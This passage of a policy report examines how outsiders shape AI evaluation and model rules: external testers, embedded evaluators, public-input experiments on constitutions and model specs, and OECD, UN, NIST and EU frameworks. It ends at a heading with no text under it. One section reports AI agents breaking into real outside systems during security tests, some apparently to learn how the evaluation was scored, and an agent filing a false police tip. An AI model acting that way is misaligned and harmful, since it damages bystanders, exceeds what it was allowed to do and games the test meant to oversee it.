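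In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), OpenAI said it had given outside testers early versions of its o3 model and had worked with the American and British AI safety institutes and three private organisations, METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs. For GPT-5, outside tests covered deception, laboratory planning and cyber attacks, among other risks. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing*, the outside teams use their own methods to reach a conclusion. They therefore have more influence over what counts as a failure than a volunteer with a list of 21 tasks.

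Dangerous answers need to stay secret, but not every decision about a test does. A public body could decide how much help with a pathogen is too much, and how strong the evidence of safety must be, without reading instructions for making one. There is even less reason for secrecy in a test of whether a chatbot demeans people from rural Thailand.

### Tests that affected other organisations

Testing a model can harm people who have nothing to do with it. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity evaluation, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 700 agents joined the attack, apparently mainly to learn how the evaluation's scoring worked. California sued OpenAI in November, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according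 to the Los Angeles Times's *California sues OpenAI* (2026).

Other companies had similar failures. Between 30 July and 9 September, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models had broken into real outside systems during security tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explained that the models' instructions described a simulation, but that a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. CNN reported that a Meta model entered another company's systems during testing (*An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*, 2026). The Indian Express reported that Google's Gemini entered the systems of three companies (*Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI*, 2026).

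Some organisations affected by AI agents that summer learned of it late. In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", Fortune reported in *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). An OpenAI agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal in June, but the Australian government heard of it only in September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister considered the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

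None of these organisations had agreed to bear the risk. Companies could not have consulted them all in advance, because nobody knew which systems an agent would enter. Rules requiring companies to isolate tests, notify affected organisations promptly and compensate them would protect such bystanders better than inviting them to take part. In October Anthropic voluntarily suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. The SAFE AI Act, the discussion draft in the US Congress, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties.

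### Evaluators inside the companies

Independent evaluators gained much closer access to Anthropic and OpenAI in autumn 2026, after previously depending on narrower arrangements. METR takes no payment for its risk assessments, but its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* acknowledges that companies have provided access and computing credits. METR did most of the assessments it lists there in partnership with the developer. The exceptions include its assessments of DeepSeek and Qwen models, which anyone can download.

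METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot that METR ran in those months with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their unedited reasoning. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), a separate review of an Anthropic risk report, METR saw five passages that the public did not. Readers therefore had to trust METR's judgment about evidence they could not check.

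On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had given six METR staff access similar to that of its own employees. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish. In mid-November, OpenAI described agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026). Each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays.

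These agreements mainly change who sees the results. An evaluator who can examine internal data and publish conclusions makes it harder for a company to hide a failure. Anthropic compares its evaluators to the examiners regulators place inside banks, but bank examiners work for a public authority that can order a bank to change. METR can publish criticism but cannot order a company to change. The SAFE AI Act would come closer to the banking model by putting government evaluators inside AI companies.

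Independent experts also differ from affected people. METR's independence lets it disagree with Anthropic but gives it no mandate to accept risks on behalf of Australian patients or the Philadelphia police. Its staff may be very good at detecting a model that deceives its monitors but not know which answers a nurse would find dangerous. Nurses could choose the failures that matter in a medical chatbot, evaluators could test for them, and the nurses could review the results, as OECD guidance encourages stakeholders to do. To stop a release, they would still need the developer's agreement or a regulator's support.

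## What happened when AI companies asked the public how models should behave?

Anthropic sets out how its models should behave in a document it calls Claude's constitution, and OpenAI does the same in its Model Spec. Since 2023, both companies and Meta have asked the public what they think of such rules. Each time, the company decided what to adopt, and outsiders can trace only a few small changes to what people said.

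### Collective Constitutional AI

The best-documented experiment is Collective Constitutional AI, which Anthropic ran in 2023 with the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit that works on public input into technology. It built on Constitutional AI, a training method that replaces many human ratings with written principles. A model writes two answers to a request, a model picks the one that better fits a principle such as "Choose the response that is least threatening or aggressive", and training makes answers like the chosen one more likely. Anthropic's staff had put together Claude's principles from sources such as the UN's Universal Declaration of Human Rights. In *CIP and Anthropic launch Collective Constitutional AI*, the Collective Intelligence Project says written principles appealed to it because the public can understand them and help write them.

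For *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024), Huang, Liao and colleagues recruited 1,002 American adults through a survey company. The sample matched the population by age, gender, income and region, but not by race, which the company's tools could not track. The researchers admitted only people who had recently read about generative AI and discussed it with friends or family, because earlier trials without this filter had produced too many useless answers. The filter excluded people who had never followed the subject, though chatbots may affect them too.

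Participants used Polis, an open-source website for finding out what large groups think. Polis shows people short statements, which they vote on by choosing "agree", "disagree" or "pass", and lets them add their own. Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* (2023) notes that governments, academics and independent media had used Polis before. The researchers supplied the first 21 statements. They expected some to be controversial, such as the statement that the AI should prioritise the needs of marginalised communities. Participants added 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.

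The researchers then removed duplicates, nonsense, hateful remarks and anything they considered irrelevant, which left 275 statements. They removed "The AI should report illegal activity" because changing the principles could not give a model that ability. But an AI company can report crimes, and when it should do so became a public controversy after the Tumbler Ridge shooting. The participant had raised a real issue, but the process covered only what a chatbot writes.

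### How Polis measures agreement between groups

Polis divides participants into groups by how they vote. It places people who voted alike close together on a map, and an algorithm then splits the map into clusters. Here it found two groups, one with about two thirds of the participants and the other with about a third. To score a statement, the researchers estimated how likely a random member of each group was to agree with it and multiplied the results:

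**group-aware consensus = P(agree, group A) × P(agree, group B)**

Suppose 95 percent of group A and 68 percent of group B agree with one statement, while 86 percent of each group agree with another. If group A is twice as large as group B, both statements have 86 percent support overall. But multiplying the two groups' agreement rates gives the first statement a score of 0.65 (0.95 × 0.68) and the second a score of 0.74 (0.86 × 0.86). The cutoff was 0.723, so only the second would have entered the constitution.

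*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) praises the experiment but calls it a kind of majority rule. That is a little unfair, because the formula lets the smaller group block a statement that the larger one likes. But the formula only protects groups that Polis identifies from voting patterns. If 2 percent of participants were blind and voted like everyone else on most statements, Polis would not put them in a group of their own, and their objections to a particular statement would hardly affect its score.

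The cutoff came from Anthropic's existing constitution. The researchers counted 95 distinct ideas in it and took the highest-scoring public statements until they had the same number, because they knew the training method worked with a document of that size. But this meant that how much agreement a public proposal needed depended on the length of a text the company had written.

Selecting for consensus also removed many of the hardest questions. One statement put the common good above individual rights, and another put individual liberty above collective welfare. Neither was selected, because the two groups disagreed about them. Participants also voted on each statement separately, so they never had to say which should take priority when two conflicted. The finished constitution includes principles favoring both the least toxic answer and the one most likely to go along with a conversation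 "without filter". Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they left the model to resolve such conflicts.

### From statements to a trained model

Next, the researchers merged similar statements and reworded them as instructions. "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful." This produced a public constitution of 75 principles, compared with 58 in Anthropic's standard one. About half of the concepts appeared in both. The public version put more weight on objectivity and on access for people with disabilities, and it more often described good behaviour than bad. Unlike Anthropic's, it did not tell the model to avoid sounding like a medical authority or to keep its answers suitable for children.

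The rewording sometimes had odd effects. One public principle favoured the answer that "most indicates learning from mistakes and improvement". Asked whether it could learn new things, the public model answered "Absolutely!" and said it was designed to learn continuously. The standard model said, more accurately, that it could not learn from its conversations. The principle's proposer probably wanted an AI that improves, but the wording favoured answers that gave the impression of improvement. Another principle favoured the "least scary" response, and the public model refused to tell a frightening story even when the user wanted one.

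To compare the two constitutions, the researchers trained one model on each and kept everything else the same. They tested both models on exam questions (MMLU) and school mathematics (GSM8K), and paid people to compare the two models' answers. The Elo scores in the table convert wins in these comparisons into points, with Claude Instant 1.2, an existing Anthropic model, set at zero. Each score has a margin of error of about 9 points.

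| Test | Public constitution | Standard constitution |
|---|---|---|
| Exam questions | 72.3% | 72.4% |
| School mathematics | 85.6% | 85.2% |
| Helpfulness (Elo) | 6 | 8 |
| Harmlessness (Elo) | 0 | 22 |

Public input therefore barely reduced the model's ability. Huang and colleagues also describe the two models as equally harmless, although raters slightly preferred the standard one. Its 22-point lead corresponds to winning about 53 percent of comparisons and was only just statistically significant.

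The clearest difference was in bias. The test used questions that the model did not have enough information to answer, to see whether it fell back on stereotypes. For example, a question might mention a young person and an old one and ask which is forgetful. The public model was less biased in all nine categories, including age and race, and the improvement was especially large for disability. The public model was also slightly less likely to express the political opinions of any group of Americans, probably because it declined to give an opinion more often.

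These results support the argument that outsiders notice things developers miss. Anthropic's staff could have written a principle about disability but had not. The researchers had no direct way to measure whether the model followed each principle, so the experiment does not show that it followed the public's principles in general. *C3AI* (2025), a later paper on writing constitutions, observed that nobody had yet investigated whether models follow each principle. Since the researchers trained only one model on each constitution, some of the differences could also be due to chance.

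### What reached Claude

The instructions had told participants that Anthropic would use the rules "to directly instruct our AI chatbot's behavior" and that they would "play a part in the decision-making processes at a leading AI lab". The model trained on all their principles was an experiment. For the Claude models released in March 2024, Anthropic added one principle from the process, that Claude should be understanding of people with disabilities and accessible to them. *The Claude 3 Model Family* reports that this reduced stereotyping and that most of the other principles were the same as in May 2023. Anthropic's existing constitution already contained some of the public's ideas, but dozens were missing.

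In January 2026 Anthropic replaced the list of principles with a long document that explains the reasons for the behaviour it wants. It said it had sought feedback from outside experts and earlier versions of Claude, and would probably keep consulting experts in fields such as law, philosophy, theology and psychology. The announcement doesn't mention any public input into the new text. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* describes the document as the final authority on the company's vision for Claude, so any lack of public input matters more here than it would for a minor policy.

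The new format also makes it harder to insert a sentence that a thousand people have voted for. But people could still debate some of the document's choices. For instance, Anthropic wants Claude to put human oversight above its other ethical judgments for now, because a model's values may be flawed in ways nobody has noticed. An assembly could hear the arguments for and against that priority and say whether it agrees.

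Anthropic has also asked far more people much broader questions than the one put to 1,002 people in 2023. Anthropic (2026) surveyed nearly 52,000 Americans in late 2025 about their hopes and fears for AI. Curing diseases was the most common hope, with 48 percent putting it in their top three, and 64 percent feared that AI would cause job losses. In Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026), the company's president, Daniela Amodei, says it also asked 81,000 Claude users in 159 countries what they wanted from AI. Many wanted more time for life outside work. Such answers may guide a company's priorities, but they are hard to turn into a rule about what Claude should say. The second survey also left out everyone who does not use Claude.

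### OpenAI's grants and surveys

OpenAI began in May 2023 by announcing Democratic Inputs to AI, a programme of ten $100,000 grants for teams to test ways for people to decide together what rules AI systems should follow. Each team recruited its own participants and chose its own questions and way of combining answers. OpenAI said at the start that the experiments were not meant to bind it. In January 2024 it announced a team called Collective Alignment to build on the resulting prototypes and lessons.

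A year later OpenAI said it was running pilot studies with about 1,000 people and wanted much broader public input into future versions of the Model Spec. It published a full experiment that August. According to OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), the roughly 1,000 participants lived in 19 countries, about a third of them in the United States. All could read English, but they could explain their views in their native language.

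OpenAI showed each participant between 5 and 20 requests to a chatbot, chosen because people might reasonably disagree about the best answer. Participants ranked four possible answers to each request and explained their ranking, but OpenAI did not ask them to read the Model Spec or propose rules. Ranking specific answers avoided a weakness of the Anthropic experiment, in which people voted on principles without seeing how a model would apply them. However, OpenAI chose the cases, so participants could not raise a problem it had overlooked.

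To find out whether people agreed with the Model Spec, the researchers had an AI model rank the same answers according to the document. The two rankings matched about 80 percent of the time, most often on honesty, humility, fairness and objectivity. People differed most from the Spec on political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

The 80 percent figure is limited evidence that the Spec matches people's views. If it counts pairs of answers, random guessing would score 50 percent. The ranking model's earlier training also included data on human preferences, as OpenAI acknowledges, so its rankings may have matched people's partly because of that training rather than because of the Spec. An average also hides disagreements between participants, which OpenAI left for later research.

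OpenAI turned the disagreements into proposed changes in two ways. In one, a researcher read the responses and drafted changes, and an AI model checked whether participants' explanations supported them. In the other, an AI model looked for patterns of disagreement, proposed new wording and tested whether that wording brought the two rankings closer together. The researcher picked up some things the automated method missed, for example, that people would want the chatbot to respond to indirect signs of suicidal intent. The automated method could handle many more responses.

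OpenAI then reviewed the proposals internally, adopting some, deferring others and setting others aside on grounds of principle or feasibility. LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), a brief news summary, reports that the company updated its guidelines on political content. OpenAI explained its caution by saying that a person may see no harm in a chatbot writing one persuasive message, but the company has to consider someone using it to send a different message to each of a million voters. It was also cautious about erotica because participants had judged erotic content without considering children's safety or users' emotional dependence on a chatbot.

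OpenAI published its data and discussed proposals it had not adopted, so outsiders can question its choices. But it did not show participants the final proposals, and it admits that it therefore could not be sure it had understood their views correctly.

### The Model Spec of October 2026

In March 2026 OpenAI wrote that it was investing in public feedback mechanisms such as collective alignment "to help keep humanity in control". On 29 October it reorganised the Model Spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* attributes the change to models now taking more consequential actions and needing good judgment in situations their instructions do not cover.

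That reason came from the technology, not a survey, though earlier public input may have influenced some of the wording. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI writes the Spec and sets the boundaries, companies that build on its models direct their own applications within those boundaries, and users give instructions within both sets of limits.

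The new version may have changed less than its structure suggests. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found it similar to the old one in philosophy and practice. His main criticism was that many of the new examples have obvious answers and give little guidance on difficult cases. OpenAI had asked the public to rank answers to such difficult cases a year earlier, and more of that work could have been useful here.

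### Meta's Community Forums

Meta gave its participants more time to talk. In 2022 it worked with the Behavioural Insights Team, a British consultancy, on assemblies where members of the public discussed misleading content about climate change. In October 2023 it held a Community Forum on generative AI with Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab, which brought together 1,545 people from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States.

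Participants read background material, talked in small groups online and asked experts questions. They answered the same survey before and after, so the organisers could see how discussion had changed their views. By the end, most participants in each country thought that chatbots should be able to use past conversations to improve their answers, and that they may behave like humans, provided users know about it.

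This method can show what people think once they have heard the arguments, which neither Polis nor OpenAI's rankings can do. But Meta and its partners chose the proposals for discussion, and Meta decided what to do with the results. The forum approved of human-like chatbots in general, but that approval did not cover romantic conversations with children, which Meta's rules allowed until Reuters asked about them in 2025.

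### Why companies rarely do this

For *Going public*, Groves, Peppin and colleagues (2023) interviewed nine people who worked at AI companies and three outside experts between September 2022 and January 2023. Most of the interviewees liked the idea of public participation, but few could describe projects they had carried out themselves. They most often mentioned asking outsiders, usually experts, for feedback on a product.

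One obstacle to participation was that recruiting people and building relationships with communities takes time and skills that engineers often lack, and the benefits are hard to measure. One interviewee would have liked to do more but thought that making language models truthful was a higher priority. It was also unclear who was responsible for participation, which tended to depend on a few enthusiasts. They risked working against the direction of the rest of the company and got little recognition for their work.

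Some staff hesitated to involve people because they feared exploiting them or including them only for show. One described a project in which the company told them to "go back and get a different answer" from participants. Secrecy was another obstacle, since companies saw little advantage in publishing their methods and some regarded them as intellectual property. One interviewee doubted that public pressure would help, because years of bad headlines about technology companies had not affected share prices or revenue.

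General-purpose models made it harder to consult the public. People can easily comment on an app for booking a doctor's appointment, but they have few specifics to respond to when a model might write poems, contracts or computer viruses. One team held a broad discussion of the benefits and harms of AI models, but the company did not find the results useful.

The sample was small and not representative. Groves and colleagues sent 47 personal invitations, and many of those who accepted were already interested in participation, so the average company may do even less. The interviews also took place before the main experiments at Anthropic and OpenAI. Those experiments show that companies can overcome at least the last obstacle, by asking about general rules or showing people specific conversations. They do less to change the incentives, and interviewees wanted regulation to do that. Two pointed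 to American medical device rules, which they said require companies to involve patients. But one also expected companies to look for ways around any such rule.

### The companies' reasons for keeping the final decision

When OpenAI introduced its 2025 experiment, it wrote that no single person or organisation should decide for everyone how an AI should ideally behave. But it kept the final decision for itself, as Anthropic and Meta did, and some of their reasons for doing so are good.

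The most persuasive argument for overruling participants is that they lack information about risks. Someone ranking four answers cannot see how often people try to misuse a feature, or what happens when millions use it at once. But that is a reason to try informing participants better before overruling them. OpenAI could have described the danger of mass political persuasion and asked them to rank the answers again. Some details of attacks have to stay secret, though a general explanation usually would not help an attacker.

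A company can reasonably reject a proposal as infeasible if its model cannot do what people ask. For example, a chatbot may be unable to tell an adult from a child. But the company alone judges what is feasible, and it has an interest in calling an expensive change impossible. Independent evaluators with access to the models could check these judgments.

Both companies also point out that about 1,000 people cannot speak for everyone. Huang and colleagues avoided presenting their results as the will of the American public. This is a fair reason not to treat one survey as a mandate, but the employees who would otherwise decide are fewer and less representative. A company that can survey 52,000 people about their hopes could also ask more than 1,000 people about its rules.

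OpenAI also responds to disagreement by letting users customise their chatbots. This works well for tone or length, but neither customisation nor switching to another chatbot protects people whom a user harms. Protecting them requires limits that apply to every user. OpenAI says it is less likely to adopt public proposals the higher they rank in its hierarchy of rules, especially when they concern platform-wide rules, so the public has the least influence over the limits that users cannot change.

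## What do due diligence guidance and law require?

Under the main international guidelines and European laws on responsible business, companies should listen to the people their AI systems could harm, or at least inform them. None of these guidelines or laws gives those people the power to decide how a developer builds a system or how much risk it accepts. The OECD's advice on involving them is the most detailed, but it is voluntary. The EU's due diligence directive will require some consultation from July 2029, but only by very large companies.

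### The OECD's six steps

Due diligence is a company's continuing process of finding, preventing, tracking and remedying harm linked to its business. The OECD published its guidance on AI on 19 February 2026, according to Petterson's *Analysis of the OECD Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI*. *The OECD's new responsible AI guidance* reports that all the OECD's member countries, 17 partner governments and the EU back the guidance. It applies the OECD's Guidelines for Multinational Enterprises to AI. These voluntary standards date from 1976 and cover human rights, labour, the environment and other matters.

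The OECD asks companies to take six steps:

1. Write responsible conduct into their policies and management systems.
2. Identify and assess the harm they cause or could cause.
3. Stop, prevent or reduce it.
4. Track whether their measures work.
5. Tell the public and affected people what they have done.
6. Help to put right any harm they have caused or contributed to.

The steps overlap and repeat. If a bank finds in step 4 that its chatbot still misleads some customers, it has to go back to step 3. "Risk" here means risk to people, society or the environment, whereas many companies use the word for threats to their own business.

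The guidance covers three groups of companies. The first supplies inputs such as labelled data, code, computing power and money. The second, which includes developers, designs, builds, releases or runs AI systems. The third, which includes most deployers, uses AI in its own business, as a bank or a shop might. A company can belong to more than one group.

How much a company should do about a harm depends on its role in that harm. A company that causes harm should stop and provide a remedy. One that contributes substantially should end its contribution and remedy its share. If the only link is through a business partner, the company should use its influence over that partner.

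In one OECD example, a firm sells software for monitoring workers through cameras and emails. Its customer, a warehouse operator with a reported fine for unlawful union-busting, uses the software to dismiss people it suspects of organising a union. The seller has contributed to the harm because the software's design and the customer's record made it likely. In another example, the developer of a cancer detection system buys images from a firm whose labellers suffer distress from graphic material. At first the developer is only linked to that harm, but it may become a contributor if it keeps buying the images and does nothing about the harm. Under this approach, a developer has responsibilities towards people who have never used its product or worked for it.

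### What counts as meaningful engagement

The OECD wants companies to engage with stakeholders at every step, starting with those most likely to suffer harm and those most vulnerable to it. Engagement is meaningful if it is two-way, takes place in good faith and responds to people's views. Companies should give people timely, truthful and complete information, and let them contribute before making major decisions that may affect them. A company would fail this test if it held a public meeting only after fixing the design and launch date.

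Amsterdam's consultation on its welfare model would probably pass much of the test, because the city changed the design after hearing the Participation Council. It still went ahead with the project, which the Council had asked it to stop. A company can likewise respond to people's views, in the OECD's sense, without following them.

The OECD lists these opportunities to involve stakeholders:

- internal discussions about a product's purpose and intended effects
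- product design
- dataset curation and validation
- training and testing
- the period when the system is in use
- testing and evaluation after release
- joint initiatives with other organisations, and independent assessments
- regular training for workers whom a company manages with the help of AI

The first four come early enough for outsiders to change a system before anyone relies on it. They include dataset curation, which developers have rarely opened to outsiders. But the list describes what companies can do and sets no minimum. For methods, the OECD refers companies to a framework by the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law. If a company cannot consult people directly, it should consider alternatives such as consulting unions, civil society groups or independent experts.

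### Policies, thresholds, tests and priorities

The guidance contains dozens of practical examples, and four of them bear on who makes the value judgments.

The OECD's most promising suggestion is that companies write or revise their policies, including those on risk management, with the "active participation" of stakeholders such as workers and unions. These policies govern many later choices, so influencing them could matter more than taking part in a single test. However, the OECD does not say who should approve a policy if the participants disagree with management.

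The same list advises companies to set risk-tolerance thresholds that separate low, medium and high levels of severity and likelihood. These thresholds determine when a company should investigate further or respond. This item does not mention stakeholders, so a company could set the thresholds alone and still follow the wording. It might instead treat them as part of its policy and invite people to help set them.

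The OECD says companies should "consider allowing some stakeholders to participate in or review" tests, with due regard for confidentiality and intellectual property. It mentions A/B tests, which compare two versions of a system, as one example. Under this wording, a company can choose which stakeholders to involve, or consider the idea and reject it.

The fourth example is about which risks to tackle first. Companies should rank harms by likelihood and severity, and judge severity by how grave a harm is, how many people it reaches and whether anyone can undo it. These criteria can conflict. The OECD's illustrations include a biased welfare system that cancels aid for thousands of families and a chatbot that recommends self-harm to a single user. The welfare system harms more people, but the chatbot's harm may be impossible to undo. The OECD expects a company to respond to whichever risk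 it considers most significant at the time. It recommends discussing the ranking with stakeholders and publishing the reasons, mainly because this makes the process more credible.

The OECD comes closest to discussing binding power in its advice on planning for failures. Before release, a company could write down what would trigger a correction, how far it shares the authority to order one, and how far it is bound by the rules for ordering one. A hospital software company could use such a plan to let a patients' group suspend its product, but the OECD does not suggest this. Its proposed response team consists of company staff and outside experts.

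### How much room companies have

The guidance is voluntary, and the OECD presents its examples as suggestions that will not suit every company. The OECD also accepts commercial confidentiality as a legitimate barrier to some disclosure and engagement, but still expects companies to make good-faith efforts. In practice, the company will usually make the initial decision about what is confidential. For instance, it could withhold the error rates for a particular group, even though that group would need them to judge the system.

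The OECD also recognises that a very large company may have hundreds of AI systems. Such a company can hold more general discussions and apply the lessons to individual products. Engagement on a single product "may only be practical for certain high-risk contexts". This seems reasonable for a spam filter, which few people would want to be consulted about, but it gives companies a reason to classify their products as low-risk.

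The OECD limits this freedom a little by listing uses that other frameworks treat as potentially high-risk, including hiring, credit scoring, policing, asylum decisions and mental health advice, particularly for children. It also expects less of small companies and encourages them to share the work through industry initiatives.

### Complaints and criticism

Anyone who thinks a company has breached the Guidelines for Multinational Enterprises can complain to a National Contact Point, a government office that promotes the guidelines and handles cases. The complaint can concern the company's conduct anywhere in the world. The office offers mediation or a similar procedure, which goes ahead only if both sides agree. At the end, the office must publish a statement and may make recommendations, but it cannot fine the company or order it to change a product.

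After the OECD revised the guidelines in 2023, Ingrams, Booth and Wilde-Ramsing called these offices "largely toothless" in *Targeted update strengthens OECD Guidelines for Multinational Enterprises* and concluded that countries needed binding laws. Ingrams directs OECD Watch, a civil society network that often supports complainants, so she has an interest in a stronger system, but no one disputes that the offices lack the power to compel anyone.

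OECD Watch also campaigned for two years for stronger guidance on AI. In *New OECD Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI*, the network welcomes the guidance's six steps and its emphasis on engagement at each one, but regrets that the OECD did not describe the wide range of harms AI can do or discuss governments that misuse it. It also wanted the OECD to state where other AI laws and standards fall short on engagement and remedy. The network still advises campaigners to cite the guidance in complaints. Complainants can now point to specific advice on AI, such as consulting people before and during a project, as well as to the general guidelines.

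TUAC, the trade unions' advisory committee at the OECD, focuses its criticism more directly on power. In *‘Risk-agnostic’ approach of new OECD AI guidance a missed opportunity for workers*, TUAC objects that the OECD goes no further than information and consultation. It wanted stakeholders to monitor risks and help decide how to reduce them, and the OECD to recognise the role of collective bargaining.

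Some of TUAC's complaints go too far. The guidance's warehouse example describes a risk that AI poses in the workplace, although TUAC claims the guidance makes no reference to such risks. The OECD also advises companies to let stakeholders monitor their due diligence and to consult affected people on plans for preventing harm. But TUAC is right about the main point, because a company that follows this advice can still adopt a plan that the workers reject.

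Linis-Dinco makes a more radical objection in *Manushya’s Statement on the OECD Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI*, written for a human rights foundation that works in Southeast Asia. She argues that human rights violations should not be classed as risks, because a company can manage a risk or accept it for the sake of progress. She also objects that the OECD only asks companies to "consider" staying out of places where they cannot respect human rights. The OECD can reply that by "risks" it means risks to people, and that it expects companies to stop the harm they cause. But it also invites companies to weigh protective measures against the benefits of using an AI system, so her worry about trade-offs has some basis.

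### The UN principles and the NIST framework

The OECD designed its approach to match the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the UN Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011. Under these principles, companies should assess their effects on human rights through meaningful consultation with potentially affected groups. The extent of consultation depends on the company's size and the nature of its work. Companies should start this process as early as possible in a new activity. When they check whether their measures have worked, they should seek feedback from affected people.

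Under the principles, a company should provide or take part in a procedure for complaints about harm, and should consult the people meant to use it about how it should work. The principles are not a treaty and create no legal duty for companies. As with the assessment, consultation gives people a say in the procedure but no vote.

The AI Risk Management Framework (2023) of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is also voluntary. It divides the work into governing, mapping, measuring and managing risks. NIST recommends collecting feedback from people outside the team that built a system, but deliberately does not prescribe how much risk is tolerable. The organisation using the framework decides this and documents its decision. The OECD notes that the organisation's options include reducing a risk, avoiding it, transferring it to someone else or accepting it.

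This freedom also affects who is consulted. NIST advises organisations to consult affected communities in their assessments "as necessary per organizational risk tolerance", so a company that tolerates more risk may see less need to talk to the people who bear it. NIST has a fair reason for leaving the level of risk tolerance open, since hospitals and game studios can both use the framework and no single level would suit them. But it could still have recommended that affected people help to choose the level.

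### The EU's due diligence directive

The EU turned part of the OECD's approach into law with its Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive of 2024, then cut the directive back before any company had to comply. The amendments, part of a package called Omnibus I, entered into force on 18 March 2026.

According to the European Parliament's *Certain corporate sustainability reporting and due diligence requirements (Omnibus I)* (2026), the directive now applies to EU companies with more than 5,000 employees and a worldwide turnover above €1.5 billion. It also applies to non-EU companies with a turnover above €1.5 billion in the EU, however few people they employ, so an American AI developer with a small staff and large European sales could fall under it. Member states must write the directive into national law by 26 July 2028, and companies must comply by July 2029.

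Covered companies will have to consult stakeholders, but at fewer points than the EU originally planned. *Breakdown* (2025), a summary of the amendments, counts three compulsory stages where there used to be five. Companies must still consult people when they:

- gather information to identify, assess and rank harms
- draw up plans to prevent or correct them
- decide on remedies

Companies no longer have to consult people before they suspend a business partner, or when they choose indicators for monitoring their progress. Deleting the second requirement matters for AI because the choice of indicator can decide which harm becomes visible, as it did in Amsterdam. A company in a similar position will have to consult people about the harm, but not specifically about which measure to track.

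The EU also narrowed its definition of a stakeholder, which now covers workers at the company and its business partners, their unions and representatives, and individuals or communities whose rights or interests the company could directly affect. The old definition also named consumers and some civil society organisations. Consumers can still qualify if a product directly affects them.

The directive requires companies to give those who qualify relevant information and to protect them from retaliation. If a company refuses a reasoned request for more information, it must explain the refusal in writing. DLA Piper's *Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive* advises personnel departments to prepare by mapping risks to labour rights and giving workers effective ways to raise concerns.

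National authorities will enforce the rules and can fine companies up to 3 percent of their worldwide turnover. Shift, a nonprofit that works on business and human rights, points out that companies also remain liable under national law. But the EU dropped its common rule on civil liability, so a victim's chances of compensation may depend on the country.

The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre calls the amendments a "massive rollback" but still considers the directive a landmark. Member states could reverse some of the rollback by requiring consultation at more stages, because the amended text stops them from departing from many of the core duties but not from the article on consulting stakeholders. OECD Watch sees similar opportunities in the national laws, the Commission's guidance and a review in 2031, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *OECD Watch highlights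 remaining opportunities to align the EU CSDDD*.

The directive covers a company's own operations, its subsidiaries and its suppliers, which can include data-labelling firms. On the customers' side, it covers only partners that distribute, transport or store products for the company. This is another gap, and it matters particularly for AI. A developer will have to look into how a supplier treats its labellers, but not into everything its customers do with the finished system, although the OECD asks developers to consider both.

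### The EU's AI Act

The AI Act (2024) is binding and deals specifically with AI, but it requires less consultation than the due diligence directive. Its strictest general rules concern high-risk uses, such as hiring. The developer, which the Act calls the provider, must identify risks and reduce them until it judges the remaining risk acceptable. The Act's preamble, which helps to interpret the law but creates no duties of its own, suggests involving outside stakeholders "when relevant".

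The EU AI Act requires some deployers to assess the impact on fundamental rights before they first use a high-risk system. This duty applies mainly to public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and companies that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. They must describe who could suffer harm, how people will oversee the system and what will happen if something goes wrong, and send the results to a public authority. The Act's preamble says they could involve representatives of affected groups, but they can also complete the assessment without consulting them.

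Employers have a separate duty to tell affected workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work. This is less than consultation, but it may still benefit workers, because a union has to know about a system before it can object to it.

The Act also encourages voluntary codes of conduct, separate from the Code of Practice for general-purpose models. These codes may include commitments to involve stakeholders in designing AI systems, but companies are not legally required to sign them.

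Developers and deployers that breach their main duties on high-risk systems can be fined up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The rules on hiring tools were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them to 2 December 2027 at the latest.

The five frameworks compare as follows.

| Framework | Is engagement binding? | With whom? | When? | What if a company skips it? |
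|---|---|---|---|---|
| OECD guidance | No | People it could harm, especially the most vulnerable | Throughout, and before major decisions | Complaint, mediation and a public statement |
| UN Guiding Principles | No | Potentially affected groups and other relevant stakeholders | As early as possible, and when tracking results | No legal penalty under the principles |
| NIST framework | No | Outsiders and affected communities, as the organisation finds necessary | During assessments and regular reviews | No penalty under the framework |
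| EU due diligence directive | Yes, for very large companies from July 2029 | Workers, unions and people directly affected | When assessing harm, planning measures and choosing remedies | Fines, and possible liability under national law |
| EU AI Act | Informing workers is binding, but consulting them is not | Affected workers and their representatives | Before an employer uses a high-risk system | Fines for failing to inform |

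### A hiring tool under each framework

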